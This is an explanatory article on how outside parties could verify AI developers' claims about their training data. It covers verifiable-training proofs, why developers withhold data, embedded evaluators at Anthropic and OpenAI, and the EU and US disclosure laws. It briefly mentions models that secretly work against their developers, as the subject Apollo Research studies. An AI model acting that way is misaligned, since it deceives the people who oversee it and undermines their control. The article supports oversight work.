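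The same training run gives slightly different weights on different hardware, so a verifier who repeats it has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a developer might hide something in them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to remove these differences by recording how the original run rounded its numbers. The method reproduced GPT-2 training exactly on different graphics processors.

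Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs, so they could remove the need to trust the verifier with the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take half a year, and GPT-2 is twelve times larger than the image model.

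Even a perfect proof of training could show that a file was in the corpus, but not that a human wrote it or that the developer had a licence for it. Somebody would still have to search the corpus for hazardous content, and the auditor would have to confirm that the company serves customers the same model it submitted for checking.

### Why developers withhold their data

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding some safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The first reason has some force for a biology filter, because its blocklist and the documents it removed would make dangerous material easier to find. The second applies to almost any corpus, because a competitor could copy a successful data mixture. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) discusses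 using training checkpoints to verify that a developer used no other dataset, but adds that commercial concerns would probably make companies reluctant to share the checkpoints.

Developers have a less public-spirited reason as well. A list of sources tells copyright holders whom to sue.

These reasons are much stronger against publishing a corpus than against letting an arbiter search it and report a count. The arbiter would still need to limit the number of searches, because someone who could request unlimited searches might reconstruct much of the corpus.

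### Who has access now

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

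It isn't clear whether METR can examine the training data. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese account of the announcement, lists the examples Anthropic gave of what it withholds: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Training data isn't among them, so METR may well be able to see it. But METR's job is to assess risk, and nobody has announced an audit of the training data. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, would be a natural organisation to ask for a filter's miss rate.

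An evaluator can have deep access without the public seeing much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Details of a training corpus could easily be withheld for the same reason.

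OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covers four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow access to "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's terms promise it "relevant training data" to judge whether training rewarded such behaviour.
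- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including checkpoints and transcripts of what the model did during training.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review alignment tests and transcripts from earlier training runs. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

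None of the four has announced that it will check which books, websites or hazardous papers were in the pretraining corpus. Apollo comes closest, because it has a specific claim about training to test and can ask for the relevant data. It had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development. A claim that certain data was excluded from training is also hard to check from the finished model, since most of the evidence is in the data pipeline.

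### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. For crawled data, large companies must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they took from each. A developer may therefore have used a smaller publisher's site even if the site isn't listed. The template has sections on synthetic data and on removing illegal content, but it doesn't require developers to report how much their filters miss.

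Nobody has to check the summary against the corpus. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor whether developers have published a summary, without assessing the data work by work for copyright compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand technical documentation, which must cover where the data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could use these powers to investigate a claim about filtering, but no rule requires it to.

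American states have passed several laws that bear on the question.

| Law | What developers must do | Must anyone check the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | Publish a high-level summary of datasets, including their sources, whether the developer bought or licensed any, and whether it used synthetic data | No |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, if the developer is large, and report critical safety incidents | No |
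| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | No |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year, if the developer is large | Probably only where a safeguard under audit depends on the data |

If a developer listed data filtering among its protections against biological weapons, an Illinois auditor would have good reason to ask for the filter's miss rate. A developer that never mentioned filtering in its safety framework might avoid the question.

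SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protects employees who report serious dangers. A false claim to have filtered out weapons-related biology could therefore be illegal in California, even though the law doesn't require anyone to inspect the corpus. The state would probably learn that the claim was false from an employee who had seen the data.
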